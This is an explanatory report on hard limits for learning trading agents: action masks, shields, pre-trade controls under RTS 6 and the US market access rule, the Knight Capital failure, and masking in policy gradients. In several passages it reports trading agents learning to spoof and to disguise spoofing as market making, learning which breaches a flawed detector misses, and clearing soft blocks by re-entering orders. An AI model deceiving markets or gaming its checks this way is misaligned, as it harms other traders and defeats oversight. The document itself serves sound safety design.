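# Action masks, shields and pre-trade limits in learning trading agents

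## How a learning trader works and what a hard limit changes

A learning trading agent is a computer program that places orders in a financial market by following a rule it learned through trial and error. Its programmers define a reward, usually some version of profit, and an algorithm adjusts the program's behavior to increase that reward. This method is called reinforcement learning. Its use in trading goes back to work by Moody and Saffell in 2001, according to *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026).

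Laws, exchanges and trading firms forbid certain orders, such as those that are too large, too far from the current price, or meant to deceive. The designer of a learning agent can respond to such a rule by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it breaks the rule, but the agent can still break it. Alternatively, the designer can build in a hard limit, which blocks any order that fails a set condition, however much the agent would gain by sending it.

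### The order book

Most of what follows takes place in a limit order book, the list of all outstanding offers to buy and sell one instrument. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example:

| Price | Units wanted (bids) | Units for sale (asks) |
|---|---|---|
| 101.00 | | 12 |
| 100.50 | | 13 |
| 100.25 | | |
| 100.00 | 35 | |
| 99.75 | 3 | |
| 99.50 | 11 | |

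The highest price anyone will pay is 100.00 (the best bid) and the lowest price anyone will accept is 100.50 (the best ask). The gap of 0.50 between them is the spread, and the midpoint, 100.25, is the mid-price.

A market order trades immediately against the best prices in the book. Suppose a trader sends a market order to buy 20 units. It takes all 13 units at 100.50 and then 7 of the 12 units at 101.00, for an average price of about 100.68. The best ask is now 101.00, the spread has doubled to 1.00, and the mid-price has risen to 100.50. Traders call this price change caused by the order market impact.

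A limit order is placed at a set price and may have to wait for a match. An order to buy 10 units at 100.00 joins the queue behind the 35 units already there, because most exchanges fill orders at the same price by time of arrival. As *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains, a market order is certain to match but never at a better price than the current quote, while a limit order may get a better price or may never trade.

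Traders can also cancel a waiting limit order at any time, for example when the price moves against them, as *Order flow and price formation* (2021) notes. Cancelling is normal, and a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, has to do it whenever the market moves away from their quotes.

Inventory is a trader's net holding in an instrument, positive or negative. In Spooner and Savani's example, a market maker offers 100 units at 101.00 and bids for 100 units at 99.50. If both orders trade, it earns 1.50 per unit, or 150 in total. If only the bid trades, it holds an inventory of 100 units bought at 99.50. If the mid-price then falls to 98.25, it has lost 125 on paper.

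### Spoofing, layering and wash trading

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. In the book above, a trader who wants to buy at 100.00 rather than 100.50 could leave a small bid at 100.00 and then offer 300 units at 101.00. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling, one of them sells at 100.00, and the trader cancels the 300 units. Layering is the same trick with false orders at several price levels, say 100 units each at 101.00, 101.25 and 101.50. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) describes both as multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, that a trader uses to get a trade done on the other side and then removes.

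Wash trading is buying and selling an instrument without really changing who owns it or bears its risk, as when one person controls both accounts. It makes a market look busier than it is, and traders can also profit from it directly. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, gives the example of customers who wash trade to collect the rebates that exchanges pay for supplying orders.

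A limit against spoofing is hard to write because the legal definition depends on intent. The US statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, interprets this as requiring more than recklessness. Cancelling an order in good faith is lawful, even after a partial fill, but a partial fill does not excuse a spoofer, and one instance is enough for a violation. Two traders can therefore send the same order and the same cancellation when only one of them has broken the law. To distinguish between them, the CFTC looks at the market context and the person's pattern of trading.

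A check that examines one order at a time cannot detect a pattern that forms over a period of trading. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) allow authorities to compute the EU's indicators of manipulation over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, and single out algorithmic trading as a case where the length of the period matters. The change took effect on August 5, 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

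### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over time, normally with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Spooner and Savani's market maker is a convenient example because it is small. Its state includes its inventory and the distance of its current quotes from the mid-price, along with market measures such as the spread, the latest price move, volatility and the imbalance between bids and asks. Nine of its ten actions place a buy order and a sell order at various distances from the mid-price. The tenth sends a market order that reduces or clears the inventory.

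The most natural reward is profit and loss, which they write for each time step $t_i$ as

$$\Psi(t_i) = \psi_a(t_i) + \psi_b(t_i) + \mathrm{Inv}(t_i)\,\Delta m(t_i)$$

The first two terms are what the agent earned on its sales and purchases, measured against the mid-price. The last is its inventory multiplied by the change in the mid-price. For example, selling 10 units at 100.50 when the mid-price is 100.25 earns 2.50, while holding 100 units as the mid-price rises by 0.25 earns 25. An agent with this reward has good reason to stop making markets and start betting on trends, and Spooner and Savani found that this reward regularly made learning unstable.

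Their remedy was to change what the reward pays for. In the version that worked best, they subtracted a share $\eta$ of any gain from holding inventory and left the losses whole:

$$r_i = \Psi(t_i) - \max[0,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{Inv}(t_i)\,\Delta m(t_i)]$$

For example, with $\eta$ at 0.6, the gain of 25 shrinks to 10, while a loss of 25 stays the same. Learning became steadier, and returns were higher and more consistent. The same agent also has hard upper and lower limits on its inventory. Once its inventory is outside them, the agent may send only orders that bring it back toward zero. Although the reward already makes large positions less attractive, the limits apply however attractive those positions are.

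Training takes many attempts, most of them bad at first, so it is done in a simulator. Spooner and Savani rebuilt the order book from eight months of 2010 data on ten securities and let the agent place its own orders among the historical ones. A known limitation of such a replay is that the historical traders cannot react to the agent, which they judged harmless for an agent whose orders are small. This limitation also affects which misconduct the agent can learn. Spoofing works only if somebody responds to the false orders, so an agent trained on a replay would gain nothing from it.

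A trading agent can learn to spoof in a simulator where the other traders do respond. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, summarizes a study in ABIDES, a simulated market populated by other trading programs. A reinforcement-learning trader whose only task was to maximize profit learned to spoof, as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. In a second study, with another simulator, a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to make the spoofing look like legitimate market making. Rewarding profit was enough to produce this deception.

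After training, the policy is deployed to trade in the real market. Some agents keep learning there, so they keep trying actions to see what happens. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that even an agent that has stopped exploring and takes only the action it rates best is not guaranteed to avoid forbidden actions. This is also true of agents trained with penalties.

### Penalty, average constraint, per-step limit

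Whether a penalty deters is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a breach earns the agent 100, the penalty is 1,000, and the chance of detection is 5%. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so each breach is worth 50 on average, and training will push the policy toward breaching. In general a breach with gain $g$, penalty $F$ and detection probability $p$ pays whenever

$$g > pF$$

If a breach earns 100 and is detected 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed 2,000 to make the breach unprofitable on average. On a volatile day when the same breach earns 300, a penalty of 2,000 still has an expected cost of only 100, so the breach is profitable.

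A simulator's designer can see every order, so code that compares an order's size with a maximum catches every breach, and a penalty of 1,000 then easily outweighs a gain of 100. Penalizing spoofing is harder because it requires a detector that recognizes spoofing, which even firms with a legal duty to detect it struggle to build. FINRA reports finding surveillance thresholds set too low or too high to identify meaningful activity. An agent trained against a detector with similar flaws learns, in effect, which breaches go unpunished.

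Raising the penalty is not a clean solution either, because someone has to find the right value. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In its experiment, none of the 20 values on a grid brought the model to the required level when used as a penalty weight. Of the same 20 values, 15 worked as the step size for a constrained method, which adjusts the weight automatically during training. *Position* concedes that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty, and that a penalty often describes the problem better when the aim is to discourage something or trade it off rather than rule it out. A market maker's inventory below the bound is such a case, since a moderate position is undesirable but allowed.

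The constrained method belongs to a second way of treating a rule, in which the designer keeps the reward and the breaches in separate accounts. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of the learning loop, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action (and on chance). The constrained version adds a cost $C$, for example 1 for each order that breaks a size rule and 0 for any other, and asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

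$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the budget for breaches. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular formulations. One reason is convenience: the cost has the same mathematical shape as the reward, so algorithms that estimate one can estimate the other.

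This improves on the penalty because extra profit can no longer offset breaches beyond the budget. Its weakness is that it limits only the expectation, $\mathbb{E}$. If the budget is two oversized orders a day, with no discounting, a policy that sends none on 99 days and 200 on the hundredth averages exactly two a day and satisfies the constraint. That may be tolerable for something like average message traffic, but it does not prevent the single enormous order that a size limit exists to stop.

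The third treatment drops the average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version of the problem in which the cost of every single step must stay within a bound $w$:

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every } t$$

*FISAR* (2020) shows that a designer can turn the per-step rule into a cumulative one by counting breaches and setting the budget to zero. A count cannot be negative, so the average is zero only if there are no breaches. In theory, then, an average constraint with a budget of zero is the same as a per-step limit.

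How well the bound holds in practice depends a good deal on how the agent learns to satisfy it. A learning algorithm estimates the expected number of breaches from a finite number of simulated days, and that sample may not include a breach that happens once in a million orders. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes methods that satisfy the bound only after learning has converged from methods that also satisfy it during training. A policy that has learned to stay inside a limit on its training data can still cross it on new data, and *Position* raises this objection to both constraints and penalties.

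A hard limit, in the sense used here, applies regardless of what the agent has learned. A component in or around the policy checks each action before it takes effect. It may remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices (an action mask), replace a forbidden order with the nearest allowed one (a projection), or look ahead and block actions that would lead to a violation later (a shield). In the worked example, the agent cannot earn the 100 from the breach because the breaching order is never sent, so the size of the penalty and the 5% no longer affect the calculation.

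They drop out only if the component can recognize the breach. For size, price or inventory, it only has to compare two numbers. For spoofing, the difficulty that kept detection at 5% under the penalty also affects the limit, which cannot block an order it cannot distinguish from a legitimate one.

### What the reward still pays for

With a hard limit in place, training maximizes the same reward over a smaller set of actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts it as a strength of shields that the safety rule can be written without reference to the agent's objective. It also notes that a learning algorithm that converges without a shield will converge with a fixed one, because the shield and the market together act as just another environment. This is reassuring for performance, but it also means that the limit works like any other feature of the market, such as the spread, and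 training finds the most profitable behavior within it. If that behavior is right next to the forbidden one, the policy is likely to end up there.

How much this matters depends on what the reward makes profitable. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines round trips, sequences of trades that begin and end with the same inventory and make money from the trader's own effect on the price. In its experiments, an agent learned profitable round trips without a model of how its orders moved the market. A cap on order size might make such a strategy slower or less profitable, but each order could still pass the check. The paper proposes explicit constraints against manipulation and reward functions that follow the same principle.

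Changing the reward can be more direct than adding a hard limit. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* tries to make traders behave like manipulators through the reward alone, by rewarding turnover and trading in the direction of recent price moves. A hard limit that stops such an agent from trading with itself would block the plainest form of wash trading, but the agent could still earn the turnover reward by passing the same units back and forth with another account.

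A designer could choose a blunter limit and stop the agent from cancelling orders. The ABIDES trader took up spoofing only where it could place and cancel limit orders, so an agent that cannot cancel cannot spoof in this way. It also cannot make markets for long, because its old quotes would stay in the book each time the price moved, and faster traders could trade against them.

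## Choosing where the limit sits: in the policy, at the firm's gateway, at the broker or at the exchange

An order from a trading agent passes through several systems before it can trade, and a hard limit can stop it at any of them. The first is the agent's own software, and the second is the firm's gateway, which sends out the orders of all the firm's agents and human traders. If the firm is not a member of the exchange, its orders then go through a broker that is a member and runs its own checks. The exchange runs the final checks before the order enters the order book.

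A firm might have several agents trading the same stock and a limit of 1,000 shares across all of them. One agent, whose own inventory is capped at 500 shares, holds 100 and is about to bid for 400 more. The other agents hold 450 shares between them and have open bids for another 200. The new order keeps the agent within its own cap, but if all the bids trade, the firm will own 1,150 shares. Of the four places where the limit could sit, only the firm's gateway has the numbers to detect this.

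### In the policy

The order passes in the agent's own software, because 100 + 400 = 500. This layer has the most information about the order itself, including the parent order (the full amount the agent is supposed to buy) and the quantity left to buy. If the 400 shares are one side of a hedge, it also has the other side, such as a sale of futures that offsets the risk of owning the shares. Every later system receives the purchase and the sale as two unrelated orders.

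An action mask in the policy lets the agent choose another action, whereas a system further along can usually only refuse the order. Checking the limit in the policy also adds little delay, since no message has to go to another system.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, advises firms to code hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible. This takes some interpretation when the policy is a neural network, because none of the network's learned parameters is a maximum order size. The designer has to write the limit as ordinary code around the network, either as a mask on its options or as a check on its output.

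A limit inside the policy tends to fail together with the agent. If a bug corrupts the agent's record of its inventory, the policy and its mask both work from the wrong number. The developers who built the agent usually control the limit too, and they may also be responsible for its profits.

### At the firm's gateway

The gateway can add up the whole firm. If $h_i$ is the holding of agent $i$, $o_i$ the shares it has bid for but not yet bought, $q$ the size of the new order and $L$ the firm's limit, the order may leave only if

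$$\sum_i (h_i + o_i) + q \le L$$

In the example the left side is 550 + 200 + 400 = 1,150, so the gateway rejects the order. A gateway that counted only holdings and the new order would get 950 and let it through. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it. A gateway can also stop two of the firm's agents from trading with each other, which neither agent's own software could detect.

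Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price bounds
- maximum order values, in money
- maximum order volumes, in units
- maximum message limits, which cap the number of new orders, changes and cancellations
- repeated automated execution throttles, which switch a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff switches it back on

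ESMA expects firms to have all five controls for every instrument they trade by algorithm, unless one is irrelevant or another control serves the same purpose. The controls cover a market maker's quotes as well as other orders. Article 15 does not specify which computer should run them, and a firm could build most of them into each agent. But the article also calls for controls, where appropriate, on the exposure of a trading desk or the whole firm, and those need a gateway or something like it.

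The non-binding ESMA briefing grew out of a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed a flash crash (a sudden, brief collapse in prices) in the Nordic markets in 2022. Its main distinction is between hard blocks, which it treats as mandatory, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A trader cannot override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit's settings, and any change to those settings should involve risk management and compliance staff. A block that the trading desk can lift is therefore not a hard block. In exceptional cases, Article 15 does allow the firm itself to let a specific trade through, if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorizes it.

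A soft block has a lower threshold than a hard block and warns the trader that an order is close to a limit. ESMA suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order. That works for a human trader, who may notice a typing error the second time. An autonomous agent that can clear a warning by re-entering the order would learn to do so whenever the order is profitable. For such an agent, a soft block is useful only if the warning reaches a person, and ESMA wants the alerts to go to staff who monitor trading in real time.

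Every order has to wait while the gateway checks it, and if the gateway is slow, the firm loses its place in the queue. The gateway also has no access to the agent's plan, so it may block a sale of futures that would reduce the firm's risk as readily as a purchase of shares.

### At the broker

Suppose the gateway has a fault and lets the order through. The broker records every order this client sends through it, but the firm's other agents trade through a second broker. The first broker therefore counts 100 + 400 = 500 shares, compares that with the client's credit limit and passes the order on. This check adds another step before the order reaches the market. A clearing firm, which guarantees its clients' trades until they settle, may have a fuller record if trades from both brokers reach it. RTS 6 requires clearing firms to set position limits for their clients and to monitor them as close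 to real time as possible.

The broker's check is valuable mainly because the client cannot change it. Article 20 of RTS 6 covers direct electronic access, where a client sends orders to the exchange under the broker's trading code. The broker must apply the Article 15 controls to these orders, separately from the client's own checks, and only the broker may set or change the limits. It may use software from another company or the exchange, but it remains responsible for whether the software works. The limits must be just as strict for sponsored access, where orders bypass the broker's own systems.

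The US counterpart is *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over all of these checks, with one exception. It may assign specific regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better information about the ultimate customer. The broker must always keep the financial checks. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the rule effectively ended "naked" sponsored access, in which customers' orders reached the exchange without any check by the broker.

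In June 2026 the SEC proposed a small change to the market access rule as part of a much larger proposal. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would abolish Rule 611, which is meant to prevent trades at a worse price than another market is displaying. The market access rule partly exempts brokers that route orders on an exchange's behalf to comply with Rule 611, so that passage would have to change too. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), calls this a conforming amendment. The market access rule's paragraphs on credit limits, erroneous orders and exclusive control do not mention Rule 611.

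The UK took RTS 6 into its own law. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a review of algorithmic trading controls in August 2025. The review introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the review found firms had sometimes defined the ownership of their controls poorly. Poorly defined ownership makes it hard to say who may change a limit. ESMA's briefing does not bind UK firms, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* suggests that they may find it useful because the underlying rules are similar.

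### At the exchange

The exchange has all its members' orders, and it has the current state of its own book before anyone else does. It can refuse a bid at 150.00 when the best ask is 100.50, even if the firm's price feed has frozen. But it has no record of what the firm bought elsewhere. It accepts an order for 400 shares at the best ask because the order looks ordinary, even though filling it completely would leave the firm with 950 shares and open bids for 200 more.

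Because the exchange's checks apply to all members, the delay they add should not make any one firm lose its place in the queue. For the same reason, the exchange sets its limits for the whole market rather than for one firm's risk appetite. ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on the exchange's limits.

Some checks run on the exchange's computers but use limits set by another firm, so where a check runs and who sets its limits are separate decisions. EU trading venues, for example, must give clearing firms tools to screen each client's order against the clearing firm's limits before the order executes (ESMA, 2017). FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticizes brokers that let an exchange set their financial thresholds unilaterally, because doing so gives up direct and exclusive control.

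### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes where Knight's several controls sat and why they did not stop the orders.

The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split parent orders into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg stopped sending child orders when a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest the function. When Knight installed new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders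 carrying the flag started the old function on that server, which then sent child orders without stopping. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short.

Knight ran its main checks for erroneous orders before the router, and the 212 customer orders were not themselves erroneous. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A price control kept orders within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had. A cap on order size would probably not have helped much, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares.

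Knight also had a $2 million limit on an account that collected trades its systems could not match to a customer order. If the unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have passed that limit within the first second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades and did not display the limits next to them, and staff had to notice a breach themselves. RTS 6 now requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds, but at its average pace Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in that time.

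Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails referred to an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. When staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, those servers began running the old function too.

Knight was itself the broker with access to the exchanges, so its router's orders did not pass through an independent broker. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls at the last point before orders left the firm. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

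### Rejections the agent never met in training

Knight's router kept trading because it had no record that its earlier orders had filled. A learning agent can make the opposite mistake and act as if an order were in the market when the gateway has refused it. This can happen when designers train the agent in a simulator that accepts every order and then deploy it behind a gateway that refuses some, because a limit missing from training changes the environment the agent learned.

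The simplest failure is a stale record. Suppose the agent's software adds each order to a list of open orders when the order is sent. The list is always correct in the simulator, but when the real gateway rejects the bid for 400 shares, the software leaves that bid on the list. The policy still observes an open bid and, if it has learned not to bid twice, waits for a trade that cannot happen. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own logs with exchanges' and brokers' records of open orders, in real time where those records arrive in real time. The reconciled records should also feed a learning agent's observations.

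Even if the software removes the rejected bid from its records, the policy may observe exactly what it observed before, and a policy that always takes the action it rates best will then send the same order again. An agent that acts ten times a second would send it 600 times in a minute, unless the market changes or a throttle switches the agent off. The designer can add the rejection and its reason to what the policy observes. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a standard message format, already has separate codes for the price, value and quantity checks of Article 15. But the extra information helps only if the agent also encountered rejections during training.

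A rejection in the middle of a hedge can be more expensive. Suppose the agent buys the 400 shares and then tries to sell the matching futures, but the gateway rejects the order because the firm has reached its limit in that contract. The firm now holds 400 unhedged shares and loses 200 if the price falls by 0.50. An agent whose simulator never rejected orders has little experience of holding half a hedge, so its training is a poor guide to what it will do next.

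One remedy is to put a copy of the gateway into the simulator. The copy cannot be exact, because whether the real gateway accepts an order depends on what the firm's other agents are doing. The designer could simulate those agents as well, or have the simulator reject some orders at random.

Alternatively, the firm could give each agent a fixed part of its overall limit and enforce that part in the policy. Five agents limited to 200 shares each could never exceed a combined 1,000, so the gateway would not need to reject orders for breaching the overall limit. But no agent could then buy 400 shares, even if the other four were idle. A more flexible version would report the firm's unused capacity to every agent and adjust the masks to match. Two agents could still read the same figure at the same moment and each try to use all of that capacity, so the gateway would have to keep its own check.

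For a hedged trade, the gateway could receive both orders together and release neither if either breaks a limit. It should also let through orders that reduce a position, as Spooner and Savani's inventory limits do. Neither measure guarantees that the second order will be filled once it reaches the market.

### One layer or several

A limit only in the policy doesn't account for the firm's total position, while a limit only at the gateway exposes the agent to the rejections just described. Using more than one layer adds delay and is harder to maintain. EU and US law decide part of this anyway, since a broker that gives clients market access must run its own checks.

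A second layer adds less protection when it shares faults with the first. If two layers each miss one bad order in 100 and fail independently, both miss only one in 10,000. If half of each layer's misses come from a shared fault, both miss at least one in 200, fifty times as many.

Two layers can fail together if they share a price feed or a supplier's software, or if the same person typed a wrong figure into both. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its desks kept using weekend test data to produce real quotes on Monday morning. A mask and a gateway that both took their prices from the test data could have approved the same bad quotes. Separate control of the settings does not prevent this. Article 20 allows a broker to use another company's software, so a client and its broker could each set their own limits and still run them on the same faulty product.

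Separate layers can also each work correctly and still fail to limit the total. FINRA criticizes brokers for relying on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together, for example by failing to assess a customer's messages across connections and exchanges. If each of five connections allows 1,000 messages a second, the customer can send 5,000 a second.

It makes sense to put each limit where the information needed to enforce it is available, and to repeat it in another layer that uses different data and would still work if the first failed. Where the policy and the gateway enforce the same limit, the policy's version should be slightly tighter, so that the agent normally reaches its own mask before the gateway's limit. A firm with learning agents might assign its limits as follows.

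| Limit | Main place | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments the agent may trade | Policy | Gateway and broker | A mask removes the others before the policy chooses |
| One agent's inventory | Policy | Gateway | The agent can learn to plan around it |
| Completing both halves of a hedge | Policy | Gateway, if it receives both orders together | Later systems receive two unrelated orders |
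| Size and value of one order | Gateway | Policy and broker | The check must work even when the agent does not |
| Total of child orders against the parent | Gateway, after any router | Policy | A faulty router can create orders that no agent asked for |
| Firm's total position, including open orders | Gateway | Broker and clearing firm | Only the gateway has every agent's orders |
| Price collar | Gateway | Exchange | The exchange has live prices if the firm's feed fails |
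| Number of messages | Gateway | Exchange | The count must cover all the firm's connections |
| Repeated executions | Gateway | Staff monitoring in real time | The throttle must survive a fault in the strategy it stops |
| Credit | Broker | Clearing firm | The client must not be able to raise its own limit |

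## Blocking a single order: masking, replacement and projection

A program can check an order against a size cap, a price collar or an inventory limit using only the order and the firm's current records. (A rule against layering also depends on earlier orders and needs a different method.) If the order breaks the rule, the program can block it in one of three ways. Masking removes the order from the agent's options before the agent chooses. After the agent chooses, projection changes the order to the nearest allowed one, while replacement swaps it for a fallback such as sending nothing.

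Masking, replacement and projection all keep a forbidden order out of the market, but they differ in what the agent learns. A poor choice of method can produce an agent that trades badly or keeps proposing orders it cannot send.

### Masking

A policy that picks from a fixed list of actions usually gives each action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

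$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose an agent can buy 1,000, 500 or 100 shares or send no order, and its logits for these actions are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so the agent buys 1,000 shares with probability 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644. If the firm then caps orders at 500 shares, the mask changes the first logit to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, and the other three probabilities rise in proportion so that they sum to 1.

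| Order | Logit | Probability | Probability with mask | Update | Update with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | 2 | 0.644 | 0 | −0.644 | 0 |
| Buy 500 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.665 | +0.763 | +0.335 |
| Buy 100 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.245 | −0.087 | −0.245 |
| Send nothing | −1 | 0.032 | 0.090 | −0.032 | −0.090 |

The last two columns show the direction of the learning step if the agent buys 500 shares and earns a return of 1. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly toward higher reward, raises the chosen action's logit in proportion to one minus its probability. It lowers each other action's logit in proportion to its own probability. The masked order has probability zero, so its logit does not change.

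Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that learning with a mask is still correct, even though the mask comes from outside the policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the policy's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The resulting gradient is exact for the masked policy, which is the policy that trades.

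The proof assumes that the programmer uses the masked probabilities both to choose the order and to compute the update. An easy mistake is to draw the order from the masked probabilities but compute the update from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón also tested this version. The agent still learned, but its policy changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest problem it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% with the correct update.

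### Masks compared with penalties

Huang and Ontañón's main experiment used μRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent directs a worker to collect resources. In each action, the agent selects a unit to command by picking its square on the map. Usually only two squares are valid, so a random pick is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

With the mask, the agent reached the target score of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents without the mask were trained with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. On the smallest map, the penalty of 0.01 also led to a score of 40, but on the three larger maps no setting produced an average score above 1. Most of the penalized agents learned to avoid invalid actions but learned little else. On the 10×10 map, the agent with the penalty of 1 chose no invalid actions in its last ten games and collected nothing.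 A trading agent could likewise satisfy a heavily penalized limit by hardly trading.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify another reason why training without a mask goes badly. When an agent tries an invalid action, the update lowers that action's score. The network uses the same weights in every state, so the score also falls in states the agent has not reached yet, including those where the action is valid and useful. For a simplified policy, they prove that the action's probability in such a state $s^*$ after $T$ updates is at most

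$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the total downward push so far. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. The probability of descending there started at 1/43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training.

An unmasked agent is most likely to learn to avoid actions that are seldom valid. If an exchange accepts a certain order type only during the closing auction, the agent spends the rest of the trading day learning that the order fails. A simulator that includes a copy of the gateway should supply the mask as well, because an agent that learns about the limits only from rejections may learn to avoid orders it will need later.

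The performance gap can become small with enough training. In Craftax, the strongest network Zabounidis and colleagues tried reached a final score of 45.6 with masks and 43.9 without. Huang and Ontañón trained their agents for only 500,000 steps, which may have made penalties look worse than they would in a longer run.

### Removing or loosening the mask

An agent trained with a mask may still need it after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from a trained agent, the score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, where the agent chose about 150 invalid actions in a game of at most 200 steps. They still considered this behavior useful, and it was far better than what the penalties had produced. In Craftax, removing the mask lowered the score from 45.6 to −0.9. The Craftax mask also excluded fatal moves such as walking into lava, which may explain part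 of the difference.

The zeros in the table show why the agent does not learn the rule. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the logit of a legal action that turns out badly, but does not lower the logit of a masked action. If both logits start at 0 and the bad legal order's logit falls to −3, the forbidden order would be about 20 times as likely as the bad one once the mask is removed.

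Zabounidis and colleagues address this by training the network to predict which actions are valid, alongside its main task. Their agent scored 43.2 using its own predicted mask. But the predictions were only about 99% accurate, so the mask is not a hard limit. Trading firms seldom need a predicted mask anyway, because the size cap and current inventory are available whenever the agent trades.

A firm is more likely to run into this problem when it loosens a limit. Suppose it raises the cap in the example from 500 shares to 1,000. The mask no longer blocks the 1,000-share order, whose logit is still 2, so the agent immediately buys 1,000 shares 64% of the time, although it may have no experience with such orders. A firm should therefore retrain or at least retest an agent before loosening its limits.

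### Masks in Q-learning

Many trading agents learn values rather than probabilities. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate toward a target, which consists of the reward $r$ it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. With a mask, the maximum runs over legal actions only:

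$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{legal}}(s')} Q(s', a')$$

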